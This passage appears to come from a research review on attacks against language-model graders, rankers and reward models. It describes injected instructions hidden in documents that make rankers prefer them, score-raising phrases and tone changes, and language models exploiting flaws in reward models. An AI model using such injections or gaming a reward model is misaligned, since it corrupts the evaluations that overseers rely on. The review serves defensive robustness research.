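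The two studies can both be right, because they used different attacks. Raina and colleagues searched for odd phrases that raise a score, and a second text may give the model a reference point. Tripathi and colleagues changed the tone of fluent answers. When two answers are otherwise similar, a model comparing them focuses on whatever differs, even if told to ignore it. Comparison has other weaknesses too. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues where a program that gave the same output to every question won surprisingly often on some automatic benchmarks.

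The choice of model can matter more than the format. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions to the ranking model inside documents and tested three formats: choosing between two documents, choosing the best of four, and putting four in order. With one type of instruction, Qwen3-1.7B switched to the altered document in 99.6% of pairs and 73.0% of sets of four. Flan-T5-XL, which has a different architecture, did so in 4.4% of pairs and 6.3% of sets of four. Raina and colleagues had tested comparison mainly on a model from the same Flan-T5 family, so their result may not hold for the architectures that most current language models use.

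Ordering a list looked safer overall, but an attack there succeeds only if the altered document ranks first among four, which is harder than beating one other document. List ordering did not protect against the other type of instruction, which put the altered document first more than 90% of the time on six of the eight main models. Yin and colleagues did not test absolute scoring.

Training can make the score itself less sensitive to attacks. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, study search retrievers, re-rankers and reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. All three give each text a single score, and an attack succeeds when a worse text outscores a better one. The researchers penalised models in training when character edits, word swaps or inserted sentences raised a text's score,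 and combined this with PGD on the word vectors. The combination made the models more robust than any single method did, and also improved performance on ordinary inputs. Language models trained with the hardened reward models exploited those reward models' flaws less. The penalty requires each text to have its own score, so it would have to be changed to train a grader that reads two texts together.
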